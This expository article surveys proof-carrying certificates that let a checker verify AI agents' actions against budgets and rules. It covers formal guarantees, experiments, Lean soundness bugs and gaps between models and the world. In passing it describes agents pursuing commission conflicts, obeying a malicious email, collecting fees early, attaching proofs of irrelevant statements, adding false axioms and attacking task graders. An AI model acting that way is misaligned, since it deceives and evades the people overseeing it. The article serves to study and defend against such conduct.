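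The Airlock generates the statement that the agent must prove. It starts from the agent's view, which is the part of the state that the agent can see. Many states may fit that view. The Airlock also has a model of each tool, which describes every state that a call might pass through, including failures and partial results. The agent must prove that if the call starts in any state that fits the view and satisfies the contract, every state it might pass through will also satisfy the contract.

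In symbols, let *v* be the view, *i* the input to the tool, and *C*(*s*) the claim that state *s* keeps the contract. Let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that a call starting in *s* might pass through *s*′. While the contract is active, the agent has to prove that for every *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*):

- at least one *s*′ satisfies *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′)
- every *s*′ that satisfies *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) also satisfies *C*(*s*′)

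Requiring at least one *s*′ to exist prevents the agent from making a call that nobody has modelled. Without this requirement, a call with no outcomes in the model would be allowed, because it would be trivially true that every outcome was safe.

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros to a hotel for the first night and wants to book the second night for 850. The booking tool treats the amount as a cap that includes fees, so the total cannot exceed 1,750 euros in any modelled outcome, and the proof is one line of arithmetic. If the second hotel cost 1,150 euros, the total could reach 2,050, so the statement would be false and the agent could not prove it.

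The world may change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock regularly runs its own control routine, which takes new readings and can end the contract if a deadline approaches. The agent chooses a number *n* and proves that its call will still be safe after up to *n* runs of this routine. A larger *n* gives the agent more time, but the proof has to cover more possible changes.

A complete request therefore contains the tool, its input, the view that the agent relied on, the number *n* and the proof. In the implementation, proofs are scripts for Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The agent can write them itself or get them from another program. It cannot write the statement to be proved, because it could then attach a correct proof of something irrelevant. Necula and Lee's kernel recomputed its formula from the code it received for the same reason.

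In a sample session, the travel agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for one, and the expert gives the hotel a 5. Asking again doesn't change the rating, because the Airlock returns the recorded answer. The agent then finds Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for 900 euros. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock cannot detect a conflict of interest or a malicious email, but it blocks the calls they lead to because the agent cannot prove those calls safe.

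The agent also tries to collect its fee before the visa arrives, but the Airlock blocks this. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that it has reached the goal. The Airlock then releases the 300 euros without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or the 30-day limit passes, the family gets the money back.

### The compliance theorem

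The central theorem of *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is that the constraints hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. It rests on four assumptions:

- **Sound checking.** The checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
- **Coverage.** The tool models include every state that real execution can reach.
- **Initialisation and control.** The control routine starts the contract only in a state that keeps the constraints, and its later steps preserve them.
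- **Execution integrity.** The Airlock runs its published procedure, so each call has its own accepted proof and runs within the time allowed.

The argument is by induction on the operations. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraints. Each operation is either a control step, which preserves the constraints by assumption, or a call from the agent. For a call, the accepted proof shows that every state in the model satisfies the constraints, and coverage ensures that the real system stays within the model. So if an operation begins in a state that satisfies the constraints, the next one does too.

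This theorem establishes more than the one for Proposal–Certification–Execution. Liu Yanglet and colleagues assume that the certifier accepts only permissible traces, whereas Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi derive the corresponding fact from narrower assumptions about a proof checker and a set of tool models, which engineers can examine separately. They have also checked the mathematics in Lean. They need two more assumptions, fidelity and adequacy, to get from the recorded state to safety in the world. They also assume that the agent is properly isolated, so the parties can assess the other assumptions once instead of for every new agent.

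Proofs for separate calls can enforce the limit on database queries if the state counts them, but they don't show that the agent can finish the job. The travel agent could spend 1,900 euros on the first two nights, with a valid proof for each booking, and have only 100 left for the third, leaving the family with a trip they can't use. A certificate for the whole plan could have shown in advance that all three nights fit the budget. But a plan made in advance has to allow for every price change and unavailable hotel, while an agent that proves one call at a time can respond to what it finds. A cautious buyer might want a check of the whole plan before the first payment and a proof for each call after that.

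### Recording an action at five checkpoints

Many companies run agents on several systems at once, and the same action can look different in each. Publishing a file might be a typed command in one system, a tool call in another and an event inside a supplier's hosted service in a third. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a single form of certificate for all of them, which the governing software fills in at five checkpoints:

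1. Before the action, it decides whether to allow it, warn about it, simulate it first, hold it for approval or block it.
2. It opens a record for the action.
3. It notes the assumptions behind the decision.
4. If the policy requires human review, it waits for an answer.
5. It adds the result and the evidence, and closes the record.

The certificate also records whether the action's destination is public, whether the agent is using a company or personal account, whether the data is sensitive, and whether anyone can reverse the action. These details matter because the same upload command can be harmless on an internal server but serious on a public website.

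The certificate records how much control the software had. In some systems the software can stop an action before it happens, but in others it only receives a report afterwards, and Wang labels these cases "observe only". The design cannot stop an agent from acting without permission in these cases, but the label keeps readers from mistaking a report for an approval.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* notes that Wang uses "proof" for structured evidence, such as approval receipts and recorded assumptions. This evidence helps with accountability but doesn't establish that the constraints hold in every possible outcome of the action. For the payment to supplier B, Wang's certificate could show who approved it, under which policy and from which account. It wouldn't show that total spending stays within 1,000 euros unless the policy software had added up the payments correctly.

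### Proving the policy instead of the plan

All of these certificates concern particular actions. A company could instead write a permission policy, a set of rules that decides which requests may run, and prove once that the policy never permits anything unsafe. The precondition *spent* + *a* ≤ 1,000, which keeps every possible plan within the budget, is a small example. The payment system only has to check it for each request, and the agent doesn't have to prove anything.

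In *ActGov* (2026), a language model drafts candidate rules, and automated formal methods verify the resulting policy. When the agent proposes an action, the software reduces it to a structured record with a finite range of possible values, checks the record against the rules, and blocks the action if it breaks one. Commercial tools have begun to include similar checks. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, has a "policy prover" that uses formal logic to verify which permissions a policy grants.

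Policies give quick answers, treat every agent alike and can be short enough for a manager to read. But a proof about a policy is only as useful as the property it establishes. Proving that the rules let an agent read from a database but never write to it doesn't show that the reading is harmless.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* argues that writing policies requires too much foresight. It is easy to say that a self-driving car must not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to a crash and then turn that list into rules. Rules that are too loose permit accidents, while overly strict ones forbid safe driving.

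The purchasing budget is a small example of the second problem. Suppose the policy allows at most three payments of no more than 333 euros each. Total spending can never exceed 999 euros, so the policy is provably safe. But it rejects the original plan, because that plan pays 400 euros to A and 350 euros to B. The rule based on the running total would accept all three payments.

This example also shows that the weakness isn't inherent in policies. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi prove that the condition their agent must establish is the least restrictive safe one, given the tool models and what the agent can see, so any other safe rule either matches it or blocks more. When a computer can easily evaluate the exact condition, as it can for a budget, a well-written policy will match it without requiring the agent to find proofs.

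Proofs for individual calls have an advantage when the exact condition is too complicated to evaluate in general, because a checker can confirm a proof about one case even if no algorithm can decide all cases. The case for proof-carrying contracts depends heavily on how often such conditions arise in ordinary business software, which is an empirical question. If most constraints are budgets, lists of approved recipients and limits on frequency, policies will be enough for most companies.

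### What the tests have shown

Proposal–Certification–Execution has definitions, proofs and worked examples but no experiments. Proof-Carrying Contracts has code and machine-checked theorems, but it leaves evaluating practical use to later work, including whether agents can find the proofs in time.

Wang tested a working implementation on 96 recorded cases, produced by running 24 scenarios on four types of system. The software chose the intended response every time. A fixed set of rules did so in 58 per cent of cases, and a simple risk score in 38 per cent. When Wang removed the information about where an action's effects would go, accuracy fell to 87.5 per cent, and the software sent fewer actions to human reviewers. This suggests that the information helps the software choose correctly. The perfect score is less informative, because Wang's implementation and benchmark use the same categories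 of decision. The scenarios also aren't public, so other researchers can't check whether they were difficult.

Nguyen's *VerAct* reports the largest experiment on the basic principle, covering 28,080 episodes with four language models. In this system, a language model proposes actions and a conventional symbolic program verifies them. The agents succeeded in 80.1 per cent of episodes and violated no constraints, while guardrails based on generated code succeeded in only 15.4 per cent. Performance was 41 per cent worse when language models verified the actions instead of the symbolic program, mainly because the models lost track of time or made arithmetic mistakes.

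The self-verification result is the most useful of these because it tests a design that many developers would try first. Budgets and deadlines depend on the kind of bookkeeping that the models got wrong, and a short conventional program does that bookkeeping correctly.

The count of zero violations is easy to overrate, because a program that blocks every action that would break an encoded constraint should produce no violations of those constraints, whether it runs for 100 episodes or 28,080. The count is good evidence that the software worked as intended, but it excludes any harmful action that no constraint covered. The agents failed in about 5,600 episodes, and the overall success rate doesn't separate cases in which the verifier blocked a good action from those in which the model never proposed one. The large lead over the generated-code guardrails could also be partly due to a weak baseline.

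A smaller experiment shows what happens when the constraints are incomplete. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gave agents access to files in a sandbox and inserted unsafe actions among their proposals. Each action had written preconditions and postconditions, which Lean's proof checker had to verify before the action could run. The system blocked 67 per cent of the unsafe actions, well short of the 95 per cent target Koomullil had set in advance. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 per cent. The system never blocked a legitimate deletion.

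The remaining third of the unsafe actions satisfied every written condition, so the proof checker hadn't made a mistake. The log showed which conditions needed extending, which is more than a failed pattern match usually offers, but somebody would have to read it after the damage. The two experiments are consistent because VerAct's zero is the number of violations of the constraints in the system, while Koomullil's 67 per cent is a share of harmful actions, whether or not a condition covered them. Comparing products requires knowing which of the two each figure measures.

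### Cost and blocked work

The most common objection to these designs is that they are too burdensome. Somebody has to write the constraints and tool models, the agent has to produce evidence, and the checker will sometimes stop a good action. A company might reasonably prefer an agent that occasionally makes a mistake to one that keeps asking for help.

Running the check is usually the smallest of these burdens. Wang's software took 0.35 milliseconds on average to process an action, and less than a millisecond 99 per cent of the time. This is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to propose an action, but the software compares records with rules and doesn't verify mathematical proofs.

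Finding a proof can take much longer. No procedure can decide every statement that the logic of *Proof-Carrying Contracts* can express, and a proof that arrives after the allowed number of control steps is useless. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* predicts that most proofs will be routine in practice. The supplier of a payment tool could also prove the tool's maximum charge, and agents could reuse that result under many contracts. Harder cases could go to AI systems that specialise in formal proof, which have improved rapidly. The prediction is plausible for budgets and recipient lists, where the proofs are a few lines long, but no measurements support it for contracts with a lot of hidden information.

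Liu Yanglet and colleagues answer the objection with their tiers. They would start by fully certifying only the actions that move assets, change records or touch sensitive data, reusing earlier evidence where possible and sending unclear cases to a person. This reduces the work of certification, but it depends on somebody recognising in advance which actions are dangerous.

Rejections block less work if the agent can try again. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the agent receives the reason for a rejection as an error message and can fix its proof or choose another action. With a yield of 0.75, an agent that could make three independent attempts would get at least one plan certified about 98 per cent of the time. The true figure would be lower because attempts are rarely independent in practice, since an agent that misunderstands a rule will tend to misunderstand it again.

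Some experiments have found that checking an agent's actions can improve both its compliance with rules and its performance on tasks. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions. A logical solver checks each action while the language model is still writing it, and if the action would break a rule, the system backs up and generates another. In tests on retail customer service and airline booking, agents using Agent-C followed the rules in every case, including under attack, and did their tasks better than unrestricted agents.

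Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, used a conventional planner to work out which tool calls a request needed and a runtime system to check each call before it ran. The system beat a standard tool-calling agent in all 15 comparisons, by up to 28.9 percentage points. Replacing the planner with a language model lowered performance by up to 16.8 points, so part of the gain came from better planning. The guarantee is fairly weak. The planning model records that a latitude is available but not which city it belongs to, so a call about the wrong city can pass the check. A language model reviews the result afterwards, which is too late if the call has already changed something.

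These results are evidence against the claim that checking always makes agents less useful. They don't show that agents would stay as useful under stricter certificates, because none of these systems required the agent to supply a proof covering every possible outcome. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes that future tests report completed tasks together with violations and rejected calls, because otherwise a system that rejects everything would have a perfect safety record.

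Whether a certificate is worth its cost also depends on what it prevents. Koomullil recommends certificates where an error costs roughly ten times as much as the verification. The figures from the yield example show why the ratio matters. Suppose that 10 per cent of plans are bad, and that the checker stops all of them but also stops 15 per cent of all plans by mistake. Each mistaken stop costs 50 euros of staff time to sort out, which averages 7.50 euros per plan. The checker saves 100 euros per plan if a bad plan would lose the company 1,000 euros, but only 5 euros if a bad plan would lose 50 euros. In the second case its mistakes cost more than it saves, and the company would be better off without it.

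## What must be trusted in the checker

If a faulty checker accepts a bad plan, the certificate doesn't protect the company. A short checker is easier to get right than a planner, but it doesn't work alone. Somebody has to write the claim that it checks, the claim uses definitions, the logic has axioms, and all of it runs on a computer. If the company checked its purchasing plan with the proof assistant Lean, the trusted base would look like this:

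| Part | Job | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the checker | Checks every step of the proof | Accepts an invalid step |
| Axioms | Supply statements that need no proof | One of them is false |
| Definitions | Fix what "spent" and "approved" mean | "Spent" leaves out bank fees |
| Statement generator | Turns the plan and the limits into a claim to prove | Writes 10,000 euros for 1,000 |
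| Compiler and runtime | Turn the checker into a working program and manage its memory | A memory error changes the verdict |
| Hardware | Runs the program | A faulty chip flips a bit |

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) argues that a safety proof moves the risk to the verifier, the logical theory, the definitions, and the link between the model and the deployed system. Its condition on the theory is fairly mild. To trust a proof of a claim such as "no state breaks the limit", we only need the theory to be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. If the claim were false, some particular state would break the limit, and the theory could prove this by calculation. It would then prove both the claim and its opposite. Every proof in the theory relies on the same assumption, which logicians have studied for about a century.

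### Who writes the statement

In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the Airlock rather than the agent writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't attach a correct proof of something irrelevant. Otherwise, an agent planning to spend 1,050 euros could keep the company's wording, "total spending never exceeds 1,000 euros", but define total spending to exclude the last payment.

The agent must also be unable to change the logic. Kang and Kim require the formal system to be fixed before anyone chooses the statement to be proved. Otherwise the agent could add its own claim as an axiom and prove it in one line.

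In Gabbay's design for cryptographic certificates, the policy author or system operator sets the condition, and the agent supplies only an action and a proof. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a named authority publishes the condition. This separation is easy to lose in practice. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaborative project in Lean, notes that AI tools in code editors may change theorem statements and definitions as well as proofs.

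A checker cannot verify a plan from a sentence approving it, because the agent can write the same sentence whether the plan costs 950 euros or 1,050. A second language model's approval may be useful evidence, but no program can recompute it.

### What an axiom audit shows

Lean's core is a small proof checker called the kernel. An axiom in Lean is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Someone who hasn't finished a proof can write "sorry" in place of the missing part. Lean then gives a warning and fills the gap with an axiom, sorryAx, that can prove anything. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.

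Suppose the agent must prove that its plan keeps both limits. The kernel can confirm by calculation, without axioms, that 400 + 350 + 200 ≤ 1,000. But if the agent can't find supplier C on the approved list, it might declare "C is approved" as an axiom. The kernel would accept the proof, and the audit would show the axiom by name. If the agent had written "sorry" instead, the audit would show sorryAx. The company can automatically reject any proof that uses an axiom outside an agreed list.

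Koomullil makes this audit part of the definition of a valid certificate for language-model pipelines. The kernel must accept the proof, and the proof may use only assumptions that the certificate declares by name and Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians routinely rely on. Of the 46 items Koomullil audited, 17 used no axioms. The other 29 used only the standard axioms and declared assumptions, and none contained a "sorry".

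Koomullil sorts the declared assumptions into mathematical facts that still need a proof, cryptographic assumptions, and judgements by people or machine-learning models. Lean can't prove a judgement such as "these two sentences mean the same thing." The audit shows readers that the result depends on such a judgement, but it doesn't make the judgement more reliable.

An audit is safer than relying on Lean's warnings. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one proof tool report success without the usual "sorry" warning, even though the kernel had not verified the theorem. It also describes a shortcut, native_decide, that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom. This adds the entire compiler to the trusted base, and known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

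### What the SP1 review found

An axiom audit doesn't list a theorem's hypotheses, the conditions after "if". For example, a theorem could state that if supplier C is approved, the plan stays within both limits. Its audit would be clean even if C's approval is doubtful, because the approval is now part of the theorem's statement.

SP1 Hypercube, from the company Succinct Labs, is software that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified SP1's handling of 62 processor instructions in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, a review published by the Ethereum Foundation, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. The other 11 had several kinds of gap:

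| Instructions | Problem | Would an axiom audit show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Six that load data from memory | Proofs unfinished; four also described loads of the wrong size | Only the unfinished proofs |
| Three others | No theorem | No, because there is nothing to audit |
| SLTI, a comparison | Hypotheses contradict each other | No |
| JALR, a jump | Hypothesis excludes valid inputs | No |

Because of a copying error, the SLTI theorem assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the theorem did not apply to any real run. The intended theorem was straightforward to prove, and SP1 had handled the instruction correctly.

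SP1 had a bug in its JALR instruction. The processor standard requires clearing the last bit of the address the program jumps to, and SP1 didn't do this. The theorem's hypothesis excluded the inputs for which this mattered, but an ordinary test suite found the bug. SP1 crashed on those inputs, so the bug could prevent a user from getting a proof but didn't make SP1 accept a false one. Succinct has since fixed it.

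The project also declared four axioms, including one that an optional memory-protection feature was off, but none of them caused the 11 gaps. Alex Hicks found the contradiction and the wrong sizes with the help of a language model, which listed each theorem's goal and assumptions and compared them with the processor standard. A company can run a similar check by asking for one realistic case that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions, a test the SLTI theorem would have failed.

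### A bug underneath a correct proof

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte returns the original data. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, presented lean-zip as verified from end to end.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation and gave the code to a Claude agent, which fuzzed it, meaning that it ran the program on huge numbers of deliberately malformed inputs. After more than 105 million runs, the agent had found two bugs:

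- **A crash in the archive reader.** A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- **A buffer overflow in Lean's runtime**, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*. For an enormous *n* the sum wrapped around to a small number, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then tried to read far more into them.

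The fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code, so the claim that it had none still stands. The two bugs don't contradict the theorem about compression, but they do disprove the broader claim that the finished program had no implementation bugs.

A runtime bug can also undermine proof checking. Lean's runtime keeps a 32-bit count of how many places are using each object in memory. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), a crafted input could make that count overflow, so that the kernel kept using memory the runtime had already released. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, the kernel could then accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

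### False proofs that checkers accepted

AI tools helped find several soundness bugs in Lean in 2026. Patrick Hulin found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that the bug was fixed on 22 July. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel. People who used comparator, a tool that checks suspicious proofs separately, were safe from it.

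A more serious bug emerged within a week. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the Lean bug worked even through comparator. Nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

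An axiom audit would not have caught this kind of bug. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a proof of 0 = 1 that used no axioms and passed full kernel checking.

The display can mislead people even when the kernel is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a bug in a function that extracts parts of a text made Lean 4.33.1 mark a nonsensical proof as checked.

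According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0, its three soundness bugs need deliberately constructed input. They matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source, but hardly at all to mathematicians who check their own work. An agent's certificates come from an untrusted source even if nobody intends an attack, because an agent under pressure to get its plans accepted may find a flaw in the checker more easily than a valid plan. Kang and Kim report that agents in OpenAI's July 2026 security incident attacked the program that graded their tasks before they attacked anything else.

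A second checker helps, but it may not catch every false proof. Nanoda caught exploits of one of the bugs fixed in version 4.34.0 but accepted the false proof that exploited another. A company could also use a simpler checker, which would have fewer potential bugs for an attacker to exploit. A checker for the purchasing plan needs only addition, comparison and a list lookup, and almost none of the machinery in which these bugs appeared.

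### Checkers with proofs of their own

Even programs that only check plans have had faults. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports that VAL, the standard plan validator, accepted some faulty plans. Some correct plans made VAL crash and sent the independent validator INVAL into an endless loop.

One plan validator comes with a mathematical definition of a valid plan and a proof that the validator follows it, both written in the proof assistant Isabelle. The definition takes about 50 lines. The corresponding parts of two other validators, INVAL and VAL, take 163 and 224, although the three programs support somewhat different features. A person can read the definition and rely on the proof that the optimised code follows it.

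*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) presents a validator for plans whose actions take time and overlap, with a proof that it accepts a plan if and only if the plan is valid under the paper's definition. The validator gave the same result as VAL in every test and, although slower, never took more than a second. The trusted base still includes the parser, which reads the plan from a file. If the parser read 400 as 40, the validator would check a different plan from the one in the file.

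*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* shows how to certify the harder claim that no plan exists without verifying the most complicated program, an ordinary model checker. A verified translator turns the planning problem into a form the model checker can search, and a verified checker then examines the model checker's certificate.

Testing is useful even for a verified checker. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified certificate checker for small programs that run inside an operating system, much like Necula and Lee's packet filters. The checker processed about 64 million altered certificates without a crash or memory error. The same test found five bugs in an existing unverified checker, including an invalid memory read triggered by a 180-byte certificate. Since the proof already covered Keel's logic, the fuzzing tested the proof's assumptions, such as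 whether the compiled code behaves as the proof's model of the C language predicts.

### Checking without seeing the data

A supplier or an auditor may want to know that the purchasing plan passed its check, but the company may not want to reveal its prices. The company can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that data meeting a condition exist without revealing the data.

Gabbay's method turns the condition into a calculation that gives zero if the condition holds and a positive number if it doesn't. An equation *t* = *u* becomes (*t* − *u*)². "And" becomes addition, because non-negative numbers add up to zero only if they are all zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is.

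If the approved suppliers have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the rule that supplier *x* is approved becomes:

(*x* − 1)² × (*x* − 2)² × (*x* − 3)² = 0

The result is 0 for supplier 2 and 9 × 4 × 1 = 36 for supplier 4, which is unapproved. The budget term is 0 if the total is at most 1,000 euros and 1 otherwise. The company adds up the terms for the three payments and the budget, then produces a short cryptographic proof that the sum is zero. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the payments or repeating the calculation.

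Avni and colleagues instead keep the data private with a cryptographic commitment. Before acting, the company records a commitment to the request, the specification, the output, the proof and the time. The commitment hides them but prevents the company from changing them later. The company reveals the proof only in an audit.

Neither method changes the meaning of the condition. If the budget rule omits bank fees, a zero-knowledge proof confirms only that the plan is within budget before those fees, and the auditor may be less likely to notice the omission because the payments are hidden. The auditor also needs evidence that the hidden figures are the real payments, since any three small numbers would satisfy the budget. Avni and colleagues explicitly leave both the correctness of the specification and the authenticity of the inputs out of scope.

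Cryptography also adds to what must be trusted. Gabbay's certificates depend on the compiler that turns the policy into a calculation, on the proof system's parameters, and on cryptographic assumptions that leave a small chance of accepting a false claim. Developers can use automated solvers to look for errors in such calculations, but solvers have bugs too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one that could have invalidated this kind of verification.

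### Does complexity put some plans beyond proof?

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour above some level of complexity. If this were true of ordinary plans, certificates would have a limit that a better checker could not remove.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million coin flips almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them.

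Let *P*(*x*) mean that behaviour *x* complies with the policy. Hasan proves that, for any sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list, there is a limit on *n* above which the system can't prove any statement of the form "*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*".

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for *n* = 1 billion. A short program could then go through all possible proofs until it found one that proves such a statement, and print the *x* that the proof mentions. But this program is far shorter than a billion bits, so *x* has a short description and the system has proved something false. Gregory Chaitin published essentially this argument in 1974.

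The theorem is correct, but it concerns a two-part statement, and the argument shows only that the part about complexity can't be proved. Hasan's conclusion that some compliant behaviours can't be certified doesn't follow, because a certificate has to prove only *P*(*x*).

For example, suppose an agent makes 50,000 payments of one cent and flips a coin each time to choose between suppliers A and B. Nearly all such plans have a complexity close to 50,000 bits. A checker may be unable to prove that a particular plan is complex, but the company doesn't need that proof. The checker can certify every one of these plans by adding up the payments, which come to 500 euros, and looking up both suppliers.

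Hasan recommends getting around the limit by attaching a proof to each individual behaviour. This works because the limit doesn't apply to conditions that a program can check directly. If *P*(*x*) had no proof in the system, there would be no proof to attach.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Kang and Kim use this result to show that, under broad conditions, no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, however good the AI that searches for proofs or attacks. Some safe programs also have no safety proof in a given theory. These results concern programs that may run for any length of time on any input. But the three payments end after three steps, and a checker can examine every state they pass through.

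## When the model of the world is wrong

A checker can examine every state that the three payments pass through, but these are states of the action model, not of the company's bank account. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof relates a program to a model and can never relate the model to the world. In 1997, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished a specification, which describes what a machine must do, from a requirement, which describes what people want to be true in the world. They argued that engineers need facts about the world to connect the two.

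Suppose the bank charges 20 euros for each payment and nobody put this fee into the action model:

| Action | Total in the certificate | Money that has left the account |
|---|---|---|
| Pay A 400 euros | 400 | 420 |
| Pay B 350 euros | 750 | 790 |
| Pay C 200 euros | 950 | 1,010 |

The company has spent 10 euros too much, but the certificate is still valid because it correctly proves that the three amounts add up to 950 euros. A second checker would also accept it, even one that had been proved correct, because the mistake is in the model of the world.

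The fee is hard to discover, but once someone knows about it, correcting the model is easy. A payment of *a* euros now raises the total by *a* + 20, and the same checker rejects the plan at the third payment. If supplier C lowered its price to 190 euros, the plan would cost exactly 1,000 euros and pass.

### Coverage

The fee missing from the model can break the guarantee in two ways, depending on where the recorded total comes from. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* defines each precisely.

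Suppose first that the state records the amount spent as reported by the bank. After the first payment, the bank reports 420 euros, but the model allows only 400. The real system has reached a state that the model leaves out, which is a failure of **coverage**.

As before, *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that, in the model, a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* might pass through state *s*′. Let *E*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that the real call might do so. Let Ξ(*i*, *s*) mean that the model allows at least one outcome for the call. Coverage requires, for every tool, input and pair of states:

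Ξ(*i*, *s*) ∧ *E*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′)

If the model covers a call at all, it must include every state the real call can reach, including states that result from changes other people make while the call is running.

The model is allowed to include states that never occur. If the company knows only that the fee is between 0 and 30 euros, it can allow for the whole range and still cover the real fee of 20. But the checker will then reject some good plans, as it did with supplier B's uncertain delivery charge. A model in which anything can happen has perfect coverage, but nobody could use it to certify a plan.

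The world also changes in ways that the agent doesn't cause, and different changes call for different precautions. These are some of the cases that *Proof-Carrying Contracts* discusses:

| What can change | What the model must include | What the contract can do |
|---|---|---|
| Other people withdraw from the same account, up to a shared limit | Every withdrawal the limit allows | Keep enough money in reserve |
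| A metered service goes on charging | The highest rate, multiplied by the time | Stop the service before the reserve runs out |
| A hotel holds a room until a deadline | A commitment that ends at the deadline | Finish or renew in time |
| An airline may cancel a flight | Both outcomes and their consequences | Have an acceptable way to continue or stop in each case |

### Fidelity

Now suppose the company adds up the payments in its own ledger. The ledger shows 400, then 750, then 950 euros, as the model predicts, so coverage holds. But the ledger no longer matches the account, which is a failure of **fidelity**.

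To define fidelity, we need to talk about the world as well as the record. Let ρ(*w*, *s*) mean that state *s* is a valid description of world *w*. The designer chooses what "valid" means. For a budget, a sensible choice is that the recorded total is at least as large as the amount charged. Let *Ê*(*i*, *w*, *s*, *w*′, *s*′) mean that a real call might take the world from *w* to *w*′ while the record goes from *s* to *s*′. Fidelity requires:

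ρ(*w*, *s*) ∧ Ξ(*i*, *s*) ∧ *Ê*(*i*, *w*, *s*, *w*′, *s*′) ⇒ ρ(*w*′, *s*′)

If the record describes the world when a call begins, it must continue to do so throughout the call and when it ends. A second condition is that the control routine may activate the contract only in a state that describes the world at that moment.

In the example, the description is valid at first because the ledger and the charges both start at zero. It stops being valid after the first payment, when the ledger shows 400 euros but the bank has charged 420. Adding more possible states to the model would repair a coverage failure, but here the actual ledger would still show 400, so the company has to change what it records.

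Whether a record stays true also depends on what its entries mean. A cancellation on Tuesday doesn't falsify an entry that means "the hotel confirmed this booking on Monday", but it does falsify one that means "the hotel is holding this room". An entry that lists a supplier as approved is ambiguous in the same way, and a designer who never decides which meaning is intended can't say whether fidelity holds.

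The false premise can concern the agent's whole environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests that Anthropic had presented to its Claude models as simulations, although a misconfiguration had connected the tests to real systems. No certificate was involved, but even a valid proof that no real system could be affected would have guaranteed nothing if it had assumed that the tests were simulations.

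### Evidence for a payment service

Nobody can prove coverage or fidelity by reasoning alone, but a good design can reduce them to conditions that particular people can check. In the payment ledger in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, for example, each payment uses an instruction with its own spending limit, such as a single-use virtual card. The software records the limit in the ledger before it asks the payment provider to issue the instruction.

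For payment *j*, let *r* be the amount reserved in the ledger, *u* the limit that the provider has issued and *a* the amount charged so far. The ledger is a valid description of the account if, for every payment:

*a* ≤ *u* ≤ *r*

If this holds, total charges can't exceed total reservations, and the checker keeps total reservations within the budget. With fees included, the company would reserve 420, 370 and 220 euros. The third reservation would bring the total to 1,010, so the checker would refuse it before any of that money moved.

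The design also helps if the company doesn't know about the fee. It would then reserve 400 euros for supplier A and set the card's limit to 400. A provider that enforces the limit can't charge 420. The payment might fail, but the company won't overspend.

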